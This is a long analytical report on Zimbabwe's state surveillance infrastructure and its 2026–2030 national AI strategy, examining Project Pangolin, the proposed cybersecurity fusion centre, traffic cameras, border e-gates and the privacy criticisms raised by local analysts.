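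Law-abiding drivers would probably welcome fewer roadblocks, but a link that identifies a stolen car can also identify the owner of a car parked outside an opposition meeting. In *Data Centre to improve service delivery, stem corruption*, Towindo asked the technology minister, Jenfan Muswere, whether the government might use the centre to spy on citizens. Muswere said there was no need to panic and that the aim was better services. The safeguards he listed elsewhere in the interview, such as strong passwords, encryption and firewalls, mainly keep outsiders out and do little to stop an official who has permission to search the records from misusing that access.

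Even the state-controlled Herald published an editorial calling for firm rules on what the centre would store and who could see it. The Cyber and Data Protection Act followed later that year, with some general rules and the security exemptions. Project Pangolin, the strategy's proposed data platform, raises the same problem of access.

ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe establishes national datacentre amid concern over data privacy* reported that, at the launch, departments had yet to move their data to the centre and most still worked manually. Four years later, Msonza described the government's digitisation as "piecemeal". The building and its servers are well documented, but public evidence does not establish how many databases officials had linked by 2025.

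### Cybercity

In July 2022 Mnangagwa broke ground on Zim Cyber City, a planned district of expensive homes, offices and shops at Mount Hampden, outside Harare. The developer, Mulk International of Dubai, put the first stage at US$500 million and said the total could reach US$60 billion. Mulk promised surveillance technology "directly connected to law enforcement authorities".

When Context asked about privacy, Mulk's chairperson said each outlet would have its own ordinary camera and that management would not be involved. This is hard to reconcile with a direct police connection. The information minister, Monica Mutsvangwa, said the systems would simply keep residents safe, but gave no details. Msonza names CloudWalk as a supplier of facial recognition for the project, but Context mentions only Mulk. In early 2023 the surveillance system was still a plan, and some commentators doubted that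 the city would be built.

### Phone monitoring and spyware

In June 2022 Muswere opened a telephone traffic monitoring system at the offices of the regulator, POTRAZ. POTRAZ said the system worked in real time to check operators' revenue, but technology experts told Context that it would let the authorities eavesdrop on every call. Checking revenue requires records of calls but not their content, and only a technical inspection could settle whether the equipment can also capture content. The state already had another way to access calls, since the 2007 interception law requires operators to build in access.

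There is less evidence about spyware. The Naumann Foundation report says Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, identified Zimbabwe in 2020 as one of at least 25 governments using Circles, an Israeli surveillance product. Global Voices says Zimbabwe was also a customer for Pegasus, Israeli software that breaks into phones, and reports that the government denied this. Neither source gives a price or purchase date, or identifies a victim.

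A better-documented case of political use may not have required spyware. Two women from the opposition said suspected state agents or ruling-party members had abducted, tortured and sexually assaulted them. The home affairs minister then presented at a press conference what he said was location data from their phones, along with their car's movements, to argue that they had left Harare willingly. The Naumann Foundation report found no evidence that the tools involved were Chinese.

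### Border gates and traffic cameras in use

The clearest example of working biometric checks is at Harare's airport. Travel News' *Zimbabwe automates borders* reported in August 2024 that a new border management system was operating there. ID Tech's *Zimbabwe launches online border management system with airport e-gates* reported that the airport had 14 automated lanes and that officials planned more at Victoria Falls, Bulawayo and the Beitbridge crossing. Travellers scan an electronic passport and provide a face image or fingerprint. Techpoint Africa says the system is reportedly modelled on one in Dubai, so it may be unrelated to Hikvision's donation six years earlier.

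Officials said the gates would shorten queues and curb human trafficking, drug smuggling and money laundering. Shorter queues are plausible, but the reports give no figures for waiting times or arrests before and after. The gates confirm travellers' identities, which would not obviously help detect laundered money.

The government launched the Smart Traffic Management System in May 2024 with Vitronic Machine Vision Middle East, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. Msonza reports an initial investment of US$60 million to US$80 million, which the investor would recover through a share of the revenue. The cameras read number plates to catch traffic offenders, but officials and trade publications also mentioned crowd control and "monitoring of suspicious behaviour". These additional uses are the most worrying part of the plan because they could be added later without new cameras.

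More than two years passed before police declared the system fully functional in selected city centres, according to The Zimbabwean's *Smart traffic cameras go live, motorists to get violations by phone* (2026). In November 2026 the home affairs minister, Kazembe Kazembe, said 20 sites in Harare were recording about 40,000 violations a day and that the system had helped reduce road deaths. The Zimbabwean's *Smart traffic cameras to spread to highways and residential areas* (2026) quotes no accident figures to support this, and the number of apparent offences detected does not show whether the cameras prevent crashes.

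Kazembe has also admitted that the system makes mistakes (Gatsi, 2026, *Kazembe admits Smart Traffic System errors amid complaints*). According to NewsDay's *Zimbabwe is installing AI traffic cameras. Here is how they actually work*, a police officer must verify each case before a fine goes out. At 30 seconds each, checking 40,000 cases a day would take more than 330 hours of police work. Unless the police discard most cases automatically, the checks are likely to be cursory.

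The most relevant evidence on crime in general comes from a study of public surveillance in 11 African countries, including Zimbabwe, by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain. The study found "no compelling evidence" that smart cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Cameras can still help in individual cases, such as by identifying a robber, but governments that spent at least US$2 billion on these systems might be expected to have evidence of some results.

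### What the CIPESA study found

Msonza's study appeared in September 2025, a month before Cabinet approved the strategy. It drew on documents, legal analysis and nine interviews with people from civil society, business, academia, the media and government. Msonza chose the interviewees for their knowledge, so they are not a representative sample of the public. Many of the people approached did not feel confident discussing AI, and some feared repercussions for criticising the government's projects. Officials and companies were less forthcoming than campaigners.

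The study found some benefits, including a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about Parliament. It also found that surveillance was shaping much of the state's use of AI, with little public consultation and no clear oversight of how agencies stored or shared data. Activists reported cameras near courts, protest sites and the offices of nongovernmental organisations. Msonza could not verify many claims about state systems because official information was so hard to get, and named the extent of profiling as a subject for further research. The study therefore has stronger evidence of secrecy and missing safeguards than of what the cameras were doing. That limitation also applies to its statement that facial recognition was "already being rolled out".

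Msonza points out that the data protection law covers biometric data but does not require accuracy tests, impact assessments or independent oversight for facial recognition. The study recommended that the government complete its AI strategy through open consultation, assess how public systems affect human rights and women, and publish what it bought and where it used it. It also called for audits, a way for people to challenge automated decisions, an independent oversight body that included civil society, and a ban on mass surveillance without judicial oversight.

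Interviewees doubted that a shortage of money explained the lack of consultation, since the state had found funds for surveillance equipment and luxury vehicles. The draft strategy was still not public. One interviewee worried less about the absence of a strategy than about the kind the government might write, given its record.

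## How the strategy was written and what it contains, June 2025 to March 2026

When Msonza's study appeared in September 2025, the Ministry of Information Communication Technology (the ICT ministry) already had a draft strategy and was holding meetings about it in several cities. The draft built on an assessment of Zimbabwe's readiness for AI that the country had completed with UNESCO.

### UNESCO's readiness assessment

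Zimbabwe adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, but in it governments accepted that AI should not be used for mass surveillance. According to Jeke's *Zimbabwe takes lead in ethical AI deployment*, UNESCO later chose Zimbabwe as one of six African countries to pilot the Recommendation.

The pilot used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of questions about a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. The answers describe general preparedness but do not show whether a particular camera network or database is lawful.

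The assessors found that Zimbabwe's laws did not fit together, its institutions coordinated poorly, and it was short of infrastructure and skilled people, according to MISA Zimbabwe. Their report, published in July 2025, also listed foreign dominance as a challenge and called for a comprehensive national strategy (We Are Tech Africa, *Zimbabwe Partners with UNESCO on AI Strategy*). UNESCO's report on Namibia similarly found much still to do on infrastructure, policymaking and skills (van der Walt, *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*).

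Cabinet "considered and noted" the Zimbabwean report in June 2025, according to Jenfan Muswere, the former technology minister who was by then information minister (The Herald's *Nation selected to pilot UNESCO AI recommendation*). By October he was saying that Cabinet had approved it (The Herald's *Cabinet approves National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Noting a report is a weaker commitment than approving it, but ministers did act on its main recommendation. They had also been warned about weak institutions a year before Sithole made the same complaint.

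### The consultations and Cabinet approval

The ICT minister, Tatenda Mavetera, said the strategy came from a "Kadoma draft", apparently named after a town south-west of Harare, and the nationwide consultations that followed. Zim Now's *Zimbabwe Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that she called the process extensive and said it involved different sectors of society. According to Magaya, the meetings took place in Harare on 28 August 2025, Bulawayo on 9 September and Masvingo on 11 September. At the Bulawayo meeting, UNESCO's representative praised the approach as inclusive and promised expert help from several UN agencies (Siziba, 2025, *UNESCO Commits to Supporting Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy Implementation*).

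Cabinet approved the strategy on 14 October, according to Veritas' *Post-Cabinet Press Briefing* (2025). This was 33 days after the Masvingo meeting, leaving little time to rework a 73-page document. Msonza had noted that the draft was still unpublished, so people outside the meetings had no text to comment on. The ministry does not appear to have published the comments it received or explained what it changed.

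It is unclear whether media and rights groups took part. Zimbabwe's national contact point at the OECD wrote the strategy's entry in its database, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026). The entry mentions civil society organisations, ministries, academics, companies, Zimbabweans abroad and development partners, but names none of them. Under types of consultation, the official selected "expert", "stakeholder" and "public", but also "Don't know".

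StratML, a website that converts official plans into a machine-readable format, has a version titled *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* with a more detailed list of contributors. The list includes ministries, Parliament, universities, teachers' colleges, and associations of banks, mines and telecoms companies, but no press-freedom or human rights group. It also includes "All Public Commissions", which would cover the state's media and human rights commissions, though these are no substitute for independent journalists' groups. ChatGPT produced this version from the original and may have omitted names. Sithole accepts in the June analysis that national consultations shaped the strategy and does not complain that the ministry excluded MISA Zimbabwe.

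Magaya considers the process relatively open by Zimbabwean standards, but doubts that it reached far beyond urban stakeholders or included the communities that automated decisions would affect most. Magaya also points out that the government has published no reference list for the strategy. Without one, outsiders cannot easily check the evidence behind it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations were to articles that did not exist. Nothing suggests that Zimbabwe's strategy has the same fault.

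### Aims, principles and pillars

Public knowledge of the strategy's contents comes largely from summaries. Magaya read all 73 pages twice, Sagomba's columns in the Herald discuss some chapters with page references, and Sithole lists the aims and principles. Newspapers have quoted short passages, mostly from the President's foreword.

According to Sithole, the government has three aims. It wants to bring AI into the main productive sectors, to make Zimbabwe a "sovereign" AI actor that controls its own data and systems, and to root the technology in Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, and in the national education model. Eight principles follow:

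- human-centric and ethical AI
- transparency and data sovereignty
- safety and data security
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- availability and accessibility
- collaboration and cooperation
- innovation and co-creation
- a local-first approach centred on development

The strategy has no separate principle on privacy. The closest is data security, which does little to stop officials from misusing records they are allowed to search. The same is true of the safeguards Muswere listed for the National Data Centre.

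The strategy then has six pillars, and Magaya describes the main commitments under each.

| Pillar | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent and capacity | AI lessons from primary school, presidential scholarships, a programme to bring skilled Zimbabweans home |
| Infrastructure and "computational sovereignty" | A high-performance computing centre and data centres of the highest reliability grade |
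| Adoption and services | AI in twelve sectors |
| Governance, ethics and regulation | Ubuntu-based ethics, new oversight bodies, stricter rules for riskier systems |
| Research and innovation | An innovation fund, joint laboratories, a national competition |
| International collaboration | Participation in UN, African Union and southern African AI initiatives |

The OECD entry and Magaya both list six pillars in the strategy. Murwira's *Zimbabwe's Algorithm of Empowerment* lists four, leaving out research and international work.

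Mnangagwa writes in the foreword that the strategy "is not about importing foreign solutions", but much of its structure has foreign precedents. Magaya sees similarities between the six pillars and Egypt's 2021 strategy, and traces the risk-based approach to the European Union's AI Act and the plan for supervised product trials to Britain's financial regulator. Borrowing tested ideas is sensible enough, and Magaya objects only that the government does not acknowledge it.

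### Twelve sectors, including defence

Magaya lists the sectors as agriculture, mining, health care, finance, education, public administration, defence and security, small businesses, water and environment, tourism, public service, and transport. The OECD entry also includes defence and security, but it adds manufacturing and energy and does not list tourism or small businesses as separate sectors.

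Neither account explains what the army, police or intelligence services would do with AI. UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation* lists flagship projects in farming, health, mining, public services and fighting corruption, but none in defence. Defence uses could range from predicting when army trucks need repairs to analysing intercepted messages, which carry very different risks. The proposed AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre is the most specific security project that critics have identified. Some secrecy about military plans is normal, but the national security exemptions in the Cyber and Data Protection Act would probably apply to much of this sector, so it is where people would most need the strategy to set its own limits.

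### The flagship projects

Sagomba's *Unpacking the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* explains the five flagship initiatives, which take up pages 40 and 41. They include Project Pangolin, the national data platform, and the AI Grand Challenge, a competition for solutions to national problems, starting with food security. Another, Nzwisiso.ai, named from the Shona word for understanding, is a literacy campaign that would use radio, television, schools and community meetings. It is meant to teach people how AI can help them, how to protect their data and how to raise concerns. The government wants it to reach 60% of adults by 2030, according to iAfrica.

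The Innovation Crucible is a regulatory "sandbox", which lets companies test products under supervision before all the usual rules apply. iAfrica reports that the first group would be five to seven financial technology and telecoms firms. The Mugove/Isabelo Fund, whose name means "share" in Shona and Ndebele, would invest public money in AI start-ups alongside private investors.

Of the three systems that Sithole criticises, only Project Pangolin is among the five flagships. The other two, the cybersecurity centre and the National Reality Check Platform, may therefore have a lower priority. Their omission from the flagships may also explain why early coverage paid them so little attention.

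### Conflicting timetables

Magaya lists three named phases of two years each. The government would lay the foundations in 2025 and 2026, expand the main applications in 2027 and 2028, and spend 2029 and 2030 bringing the country's AI sector to maturity. iAfrica describes a sprint over the first 100 days of 2026, then 18 months of building, then expansion until 2030. The Habari Network's *Zimbabwe's AI Gambit* (2026) also mentions the 100-day sprint.

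Magaya's version is probably the better guide to the overall plan, since it names each phase and comes from a close reading of the document. The sprint may belong to a separate action plan inside the same strategy. If the sprint started on 1 January, Mnangagwa launched the strategy on day 72, with four weeks left. The conflicting timetables make it harder to hold the government to its deadlines. The core infrastructure should be ready by about October 2027 on iAfrica's timetable, while Magaya's phases would allow longer.

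### The proposed governing bodies

According to the OECD entry, a National AI Council would set the direction and an AI Strategy Implementation Office would coordinate and carry out the work. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation* places the office in the ICT ministry. The office would also coordinate monitoring, including of its own work, using performance indicators, public dashboards and annual reviews that the council oversees.

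Sources give conflicting accounts of the regulator, the National Digital Regulatory Committee. ITWeb Africa says it would report to POTRAZ, and Magaya also places it there. MISA Zimbabwe says the President would chair the committee, the ICT ministry would be its secretariat, and POTRAZ would house only a steering committee. A committee chaired by the President seems unlikely to report to POTRAZ. MISA Zimbabwe does not mention the National AI Council, and the OECD entry does not mention the regulatory committee, so a source may have confused the two bodies.

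The choice of regulator matters for surveillance in particular, because a regulator chaired by the President would have to investigate the President's own office if anyone complained about the Monitoring Centre. A regulator inside POTRAZ might at least claim some of the formal independence POTRAZ has as data protection authority.

None of these accounts lists the council's members. Independent experts and other stakeholders would join technical working groups, but MISA Zimbabwe says these groups would have no power over policy, regulation or money. Two friendlier accounts describe additional bodies. The Habari Network mentions an ethics board and a parliamentary committee, and Sagomba, in *Unpacking National Artificial Strategy*, describes community councils and parliamentary committees that would help keep AI accountable. A parliamentary committee that could demand documents would weaken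 MISA Zimbabwe's claim that oversight would be internal to the executive, but neither account specifies such a committee's powers.

### Privacy, human rights and Ubuntu

In the foreword, Mnangagwa promises to use AI "with a steadfast commitment to human dignity, privacy and security". Wanyama, writing for CIPESA, finds that the government's approach also draws on human rights, accountability and transparency. Sithole says the strategy relies on the existing Cyber and Data Protection Act for legal protection of personal data.

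Sagomba's summary of pages 36 to 38 is more concrete. The government would require tests for bias, accessibility standards, gender equality measures, and assessments of environmental and cultural impact, and it would set up channels for complaints. These measures could help a rural woman whose bank uses software that wrongly treats her as a bad risk. They would do less about surveillance, because a system that identifies protesters accurately and without bias is still intrusive. Complaint channels are also of little use to people who do not know anyone is watching them.

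Ubuntu is often summarised as "I am because we are". iAfrica describes it as placing collective well-being above individual or commercial interests, which could support arguments for or against privacy. An official might argue that pooling everyone's health records serves the community, while a critic could reply that treating people as potential suspects damages the trust and dignity on which a community depends. Magaya takes the ethic seriously but asks what it would require when a program refuses someone a loan or freezes a small firm's account. The strategy does not turn Ubuntu into specific procedural rights, so Magaya wants Parliament to give people the right to be told of an automated decision, to have it explained and to have a human review it.

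### The official case for the strategy

The government argues that AI will improve public services and support growth. At the launch in March 2026, Mnangagwa called AI critical to modernisation and industrialisation. Officials expect AI to predict disease outbreaks, shorten queues, and find irregularities in public accounts. Edward Kallon, the UN's resident coordinator in Zimbabwe, said farmers could use AI to decide when and what to plant, and that it could help direct social support to the right people.

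These uses are plausible, but the economic figures in circulation provide little information about Zimbabwe. Kazunga's *New AI strategy positions Zimbabwe for innovation, sovereignty and Vision 2030* cites a UN forecast that the global AI market will grow from US$189 billion in 2023 to US$4.8 trillion in 2033. The forecast does not show how much of that money would reach Zimbabwe, which has frequent power cuts and an exodus of skilled workers.

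Control over national data is the other main reason. When Cabinet approved the strategy, Mavetera said it was meant to "ensure data sovereignty while managing risks responsibly" (Mushonga, 2025, *Zimbabwe cabinet greenlights AI strategy*). Sagomba argues that foreign companies could exploit Zimbabweans' health and financial records stored on servers abroad, and that local data would help developers build systems that work in Shona and Ndebele. The worry about foreign companies is reasonable, given the dispute over whether CloudWalk took Zimbabweans' facial data to China. But Sagomba also treats Zimbabwean control of data as a form of privacy, although local storage does not protect people from their own government.

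UN Zimbabwe's account of the launch also mentions a plan to "operationalize" the data protection law, four years after it came into force. Kallon endorsed the strategy but asked for clear laws on data protection and algorithmic accountability, impact assessments for high-risk systems, accessible ways to seek redress, and independent oversight. Sithole's criticisms in June were about many of the same issues.

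## The data platform and the cybersecurity centre: the privacy criticism of June 2026

Most of the privacy argument in the June analysis concerns two proposals. Project Pangolin would give approved users central access to records that ministries already hold. The AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre would monitor computer networks for attacks, so it would gather new information about what people do online. Later reporting on the strategy's text has added much detail about Pangolin, some of which contradicts Sithole. Little more has become public about the Fusion Centre since June.

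### What Pangolin would offer, and to whom

Made's *Govt unveils national AI strategy* reports that Cabinet, when it approved the strategy, described the platform as providing "centralized access to data and computational resources for researchers and innovators". Providing the computational resources is fairly innocuous. Training an AI model takes fast processors that few university departments or small firms in Harare could afford, and the platform would let them use the state's machines. The government already has some of the equipment. The Herald's *Supercomputer to drive innovation, development* describes a computer at the Zimbabwe Centre for High Performance Computing that can process satellite data and electronic health records.

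The privacy problem lies in what iAfrica calls "national datasets". The OECD's entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*, lists among the country's weaknesses data silos, which are databases that one office keeps and others cannot easily use. Pangolin is meant to make these databases accessible to other offices, and ITWeb Africa reports that the government will introduce it gradually.

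Health records are the clearest example so far. Vota (2026), in *Zimbabwe AI Strategy Doesn't Mention Existing Health Records*, quotes a milestone for a National Health Records Dataset that is "50% digitized and curated". Accredited researchers would access it through APIs, which let one program request data from another. Vota points out that the health ministry has been doing this work since 2015 through a system called Impilo, which the 73-page strategy never mentions.

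The Global Fund's *Zimbabwe Digital Health Case Study* counts 1,254 health facilities already using Impilo to manage individual patient records, with 1,900 planned, and describes an exchange under development that would connect Impilo to laboratories and supply systems. The Herald's *Impilo deployed to 1 200 public health centres* reports that around 60% of those sites, or about 750, were fully operational. Vota worries that the government will waste money building a second system. A second system would also be bad for privacy, because officials would have another copy of each patient's record to protect.

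The strategy also proposes a "national data marketplace". According to Vota, the working group that would design it consists of POTRAZ, the mobile operators Econet and NetOne, data scientists and cloud providers. Vota's list includes no patient representatives. The health ministry is in a different group, though its minister has a seat on the top steering committee. POTRAZ already has conflicts of interest as the data protection authority, and helping to write the market's rules would add to them.

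One of the strategy's tables describes the goal as moving "from defensive data protection to offensive data empowerment". This may only mean that the government wants to use data rather than lock it away, but the phrase is unlikely to reassure people whose medical histories are part of that data.

### Joining records through an identity number

To combine files from different offices, a programmer needs something that appears in all of them, and the simplest is a national identity number. The software finds rows in different files that have the same number and joins them. In the invented example below, a clinic has removed the patient's name from its records before giving them to researchers but has left the identity number in.

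| File | Identity number | Other contents |
|---|---|---|
| Health extract | 63-1047 | HIV medicine, collected every month from a Harare clinic |
| Phone registration | 63-1047 | Tariro M., mobile number ending in 214 |
| Voters' roll | 63-1047 | Tariro M., photograph, home address |

The health extract shows that somebody takes HIV medicine but doesn't identify them, and the phone company's records name each number's owner but contain no health information. Someone who can search both files together with the voters' roll could start with a phone number, perhaps from the contacts of a journalist whose phone the police have taken, and find the owner's face, address and HIV status. An official could also start from the clinic and list the names and phone numbers of everyone in one neighbourhood who takes HIV medicine, a list that none of the three files contains. The voters' roll would not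 reveal how anyone voted, since it records only who is registered.

No public description of Pangolin says it would include the voters' roll or phone registers. But the electoral commission and the phone companies collect identity numbers, so joining their files would be technically easy for anyone with access to both.

Deleting the identity number only partly protects people's privacy. In a district of 200,000 people, 80 years of birthdays and two sexes make 58,400 combinations, so on average only three or four people share a date of birth and a sex. Adding the name of their clinic will often narrow this to one person.

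### Function creep

Sithole's main objection to Pangolin is function creep, the reuse of data for a new purpose (called "mission creep" in the June analysis). As long as ministries keep separate files, a police officer who wants a health record has to ask the health ministry, and someone there can refuse. The delay is inefficient, but it is also an unintended safeguard.

The government has already reused personal data in controversial ways. During the pandemic, officials used bank and mobile-money records to choose who received relief, and at a press conference a minister presented what he said was the phone location data of two opposition women. These episodes support Sithole's prediction about how officials would behave. They also happened without Pangolin, which suggests the state already has some of this ability. The platform would make such searches quicker and cheaper, and officials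 would probably do more of them.

The case for joining some records is strong, because a child can easily be overlooked when a hospital and a social worker keep separate files. Edgar Moyo, the social welfare minister, said in November 2026 that AI could help officers who look after vulnerable children by summarising authorised case notes, reminding them of overdue visits and finding referrals that nobody has acted on (Sibanda, *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services*, 2026). He also said that officials must safeguard personal information. But helping a child in this way requires two offices to share that child's file for one stated reason, not the ability to search the whole population's records.

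The Cyber and Data Protection Act forbids reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but security exemptions and ministerial directions already weaken that rule. Whether it would hold depends partly on how many agencies get access to the platform. In neighbouring Zambia, the police, prisons, drug enforcement, immigration and anti-terrorism agencies can all use one national command centre, with no specialised independent oversight, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system*. The comparison is loose because the Zambian centre runs cameras and communications rather than a data platform.

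### Attackers and fingerprints

Sithole also argues that a central database gives attackers a more valuable target and makes any breach more damaging. According to the June analysis, biometric data makes the risk more serious because people cannot change their fingerprints or faces the way they can reset a stolen password.

Sithole's June analysis says that the strategy's emphasis on integrated data and AI-enabled government "implies" a growing reliance on "potentially biometric data", but it does not cite any plan to put fingerprints or faces into Pangolin. This inference is a guess about where policy is heading, though a reasonable one, since the state already holds voters' photographs and fingerprints, and CIPESA's country study noted recent government interest in AI-driven biometric identity systems.

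The June analysis gives no example of such a breach, but in 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people. The agency first said that 1.1 million people's fingerprints were among the stolen data, then raised the figure to 5.6 million. It said that thieves could do little with the fingerprints at the time, but that this might change as technology improved. The hackers had used a contractor's login details, so strong perimeter security alone would not have kept them out.

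Sithole describes a stolen fingerprint or facial profile as "permanently exposed", which is a little too strong for some designs. Engineers can store a scrambled version of a fingerprint template, then cancel it after a theft and make a new one from the same finger with different scrambling. This remedy does not work if thieves take the original image, as in the American case. The government does not appear to have said which form Zimbabwe's databases use.

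Sithole's evidence that Zimbabwe would protect the data badly is mixed. The June analysis cites a Trust and Safety Index that indicates low public confidence in online privacy and government websites. That distrust may be justified, but public confidence does not show how secure a database is. Magaya makes the more useful observation that four years after the data protection law came into force, there were still few publicly visible cases of enforcement.

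### Federated access, purpose limits and logs

The government has a good reply to the fear of a single giant database, which is that Pangolin is federated. Sensitive data would stay within ministries, and accredited users would reach it from outside. Vota, who is scathing about the strategy's treatment of health, calls this "the strategy's best defense". The June analysis says that the strategy "implicitly supports" consolidating and centralising data, but does not mention the federated design, which is a significant omission. Cabinet's phrase was centralised access, which does not require centralised storage.

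A researcher might want to know how many diabetes patients missed an appointment in each of Zimbabwe's ten provinces. If the platform stored everything centrally, the health ministry would send it a full copy of the patients' records, and the researcher's program would search that copy. In a federated system, the platform sends the question to the ministry's server, which counts the patients and returns ten numbers. No patient's record leaves the ministry, and a hacker who broke into the platform would find questions and totals.

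This protection depends on what the ministry's server releases. If accredited users can request individual records along with identity numbers, they can collect files from several ministries and join them on their own computers, and so can anyone who steals a valid login. Federation therefore does much more to address the objection about one large target than the objection about function creep.

It is also unclear where the ministries' servers will be. D4D Hub's *Data Center Market Brief Zimbabwe* describes a "strong push" to move separate government applications into the National Data Centre. If every ministry's database ends up there under the same administrators, data that "stays within ministries" will do so only in the sense that each ministry controls the permissions. One corrupt administrator might still be able to reach all of it.

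Purpose limits would help with function creep. Each approval would cover one stated use, and the server would reject any other request. A passport clerk could confirm an identity number but could not open the same person's medical file. Access logs record who looked at which record, when and for what stated reason. They do not prevent improper searches, but they make it possible to discover them later if someone outside the office reads the logs.

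Estonia combines several of these ideas. Its agencies keep their own databases and exchange data through a shared system, X-Road, and citizens can check which agencies have viewed their data for many types of record. Even there, a hacker exploited a flaw in a state service in 2021 and downloaded nearly 300,000 identity photographs. The hacker did not also get those people's medical or tax files, which is roughly the benefit to expect from keeping databases separate.

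Public accounts of Pangolin contain no mention of purpose limits, logs or who would accredit users. Cabinet named researchers and innovators as the beneficiaries, which is somewhat reassuring but does not exclude the police or the intelligence service. A written rule on whether security agencies could get accreditation, and for what purposes, would do more to settle Sithole's complaint than any further detail about servers.

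### What a cybersecurity centre collects

Sithole gives the fullest public description of the AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre, but says little more than that AI would help to detect and respond to threats in real time. The centre's name is ambiguous, because companies use "fusion centre" for a team that pools reports of hacking, while in the United States the term also refers to offices where police and intelligence agencies share information about suspects.

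The strength of the privacy criticism depends largely on which networks the centre would monitor. Large organisations routinely monitor their own computers for intruders, and a government would be negligent not to. But monitoring the networks of Econet or NetOne would take in the private communications of millions of people. The June analysis assumes this broader monitoring, which the published description of the proposal allows but does not confirm.

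Network monitoring can collect the content of messages or only traffic records, which include how much data passed between two devices. Encryption hides the content of WhatsApp messages and most web pages from anyone watching the network, but leaves most traffic records visible. Security staff can often work from traffic records alone. If a payroll computer sends four gigabytes to an unfamiliar foreign server at two in the morning, they have reason to investigate even without knowing what the files contain.

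Traffic records can be just as revealing. Suppose a civil servant who has never called a newspaper before calls it twice in one evening, and the paper publishes a leaked memo the next day. An investigator could guess the source without hearing the calls. A promise that the Fusion Centre would not read messages would therefore address only part of the problem.

Existing law imposes some limits. An interception warrant must name its target, and police need a magistrate's order to get traffic data in a criminal investigation. It is unclear whether officials would accept that either rule applied to continuous monitoring in the name of cybersecurity.

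### Unusual behaviour and the software that flags it

Older security software blocks any file that matches a list of known threats, so it misses attacks that nobody has listed yet. Anomaly detection tries to catch these by first recording activity over several weeks to establish what is normal for each account or device.

A clerk's computer might send 200 megabytes on an average day, with a typical variation (the standard deviation) of 50. If the operators set the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, the software will flag any day above 350 megabytes. Real systems compare many such measures at once, including the time of day and the destination, and often use machine learning instead of a fixed formula.

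A flag means only that something was unusual. The clerk may have been sending the year-end accounts. The method can also miss a theft if the intruder was already stealing files while the software was recording its baseline, because the theft then counts as normal.

Political activity can look suspicious to a security analyst. A new account that sends the same text to thousands of strangers may belong to a phishing gang, which uses fake messages to trick people out of passwords or money, or to a trade union calling a strike. An employee who suddenly begins sending encrypted files to new contacts may be selling secrets to a competitor or reporting corruption to a journalist. To tell these cases apart, the analyst usually has to find out who the sender is or what they said, which means investigating a person rather than defending a network.

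The boundary is especially hard to draw under Zimbabwean law because the Act that strengthened the law on hacking also created offences for things people say online. An instruction to detect "cybercrime" could include both. MISA Zimbabwe raised a related concern in July, warning that under the pending telecommunications bill officials could use broad definitions of "cyber threats" or "national security" to justify blocking content or shutting down networks. A definition limited to attacks on computers, such as malware, break-ins and attempts to overload a service, would remove much of the difficulty and hardly hinder the defenders.

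### A hundred threats among ten million people

Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it searches a large population for something rare. In the following hypothetical case, the software monitors 10 million users, 100 of whom are real threats. It detects 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real threats (100) | 99 | 1 |
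| Other users (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

The software flags 100,098 people, of whom 99, or about one in a thousand, are real threats. If analysts spent ten minutes on each flag, they would need about 16,700 hours, a year's work for roughly eight people. They could not keep up if the software produced that many flags every day. If the false alarm rate were reduced to one in 10,000, the software would still flag about 1,000 innocent people, and ten out of every eleven flags would be wrong.

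Security engineers know this problem well. They rank alarms by seriousness, wait for several signs of trouble before acting, and may run a second test on anything the first one flags. Fraud is also much more common than espionage, so a larger share of fraud alarms will be real.

How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on their consequences. A bank can tolerate many if each one only delays a payment for two minutes while it checks with the customer, but the police cannot reasonably seize phones on evidence that is wrong 999 times in a thousand. These figures are invented and are not estimates of how accurate a Zimbabwean system would be, but they are a good reason to ask what officials could do to someone based on a flag alone. Sithole notes that AI systems can make automated decisions about threats, and the strategy apparently sets no limit on which decisions they can make.

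### The government's case on fraud

The government's main argument for AI in cybersecurity is that criminals already use it. "You must fight AI with AI," said the ICT minister, Tatenda Mavetera. At a conference in Nyanga in April 2026, Mavetera said that mobile-money fraud was costing Zimbabwe more than US$30 million a year and that phishing attacks had risen by over 40% (Onyeagoro, 2026, *Zimbabwe Expands Digital Security Framework Amid Growing Online Threats*). *Zimbabwe declares war on rising AI-driven fraud* (ITWeb Africa) reports that criminals clone the voices of relatives to deceive pensioners and use malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection.

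The argument about speed is convincing. NewsDay's *How Zim must fight intelligent cybercrime with intelligent defence* points out that an attacker's software can produce thousands of versions of a phishing message in seconds, and that the damage is done before a human analyst notices. No ministry could hire enough people to check every message.

The US$30 million figure covers mobile-money fraud in general, and neither account of the speech gives the share that involved AI or the ministry's method for calculating the total. More importantly, banks and mobile-money companies can look for suspicious payments in the transaction records they already hold, without a state centre that monitors everyone's communications. The fraud figures therefore make a reasonable case for better fraud detection and a much weaker one for the broad monitoring that Sithole fears.

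Mavetera also said that a National Security Operations Centre was nearly complete. Analysts at such centres usually watch for alarms around the clock and coordinate the response to an attack. According to Mavetera, the government was also setting up a Computer Incident Response Team, planned to train 10,000 cybersecurity professionals, and expected to launch a Zimbabwe AI Cyber Shield within 12 months.

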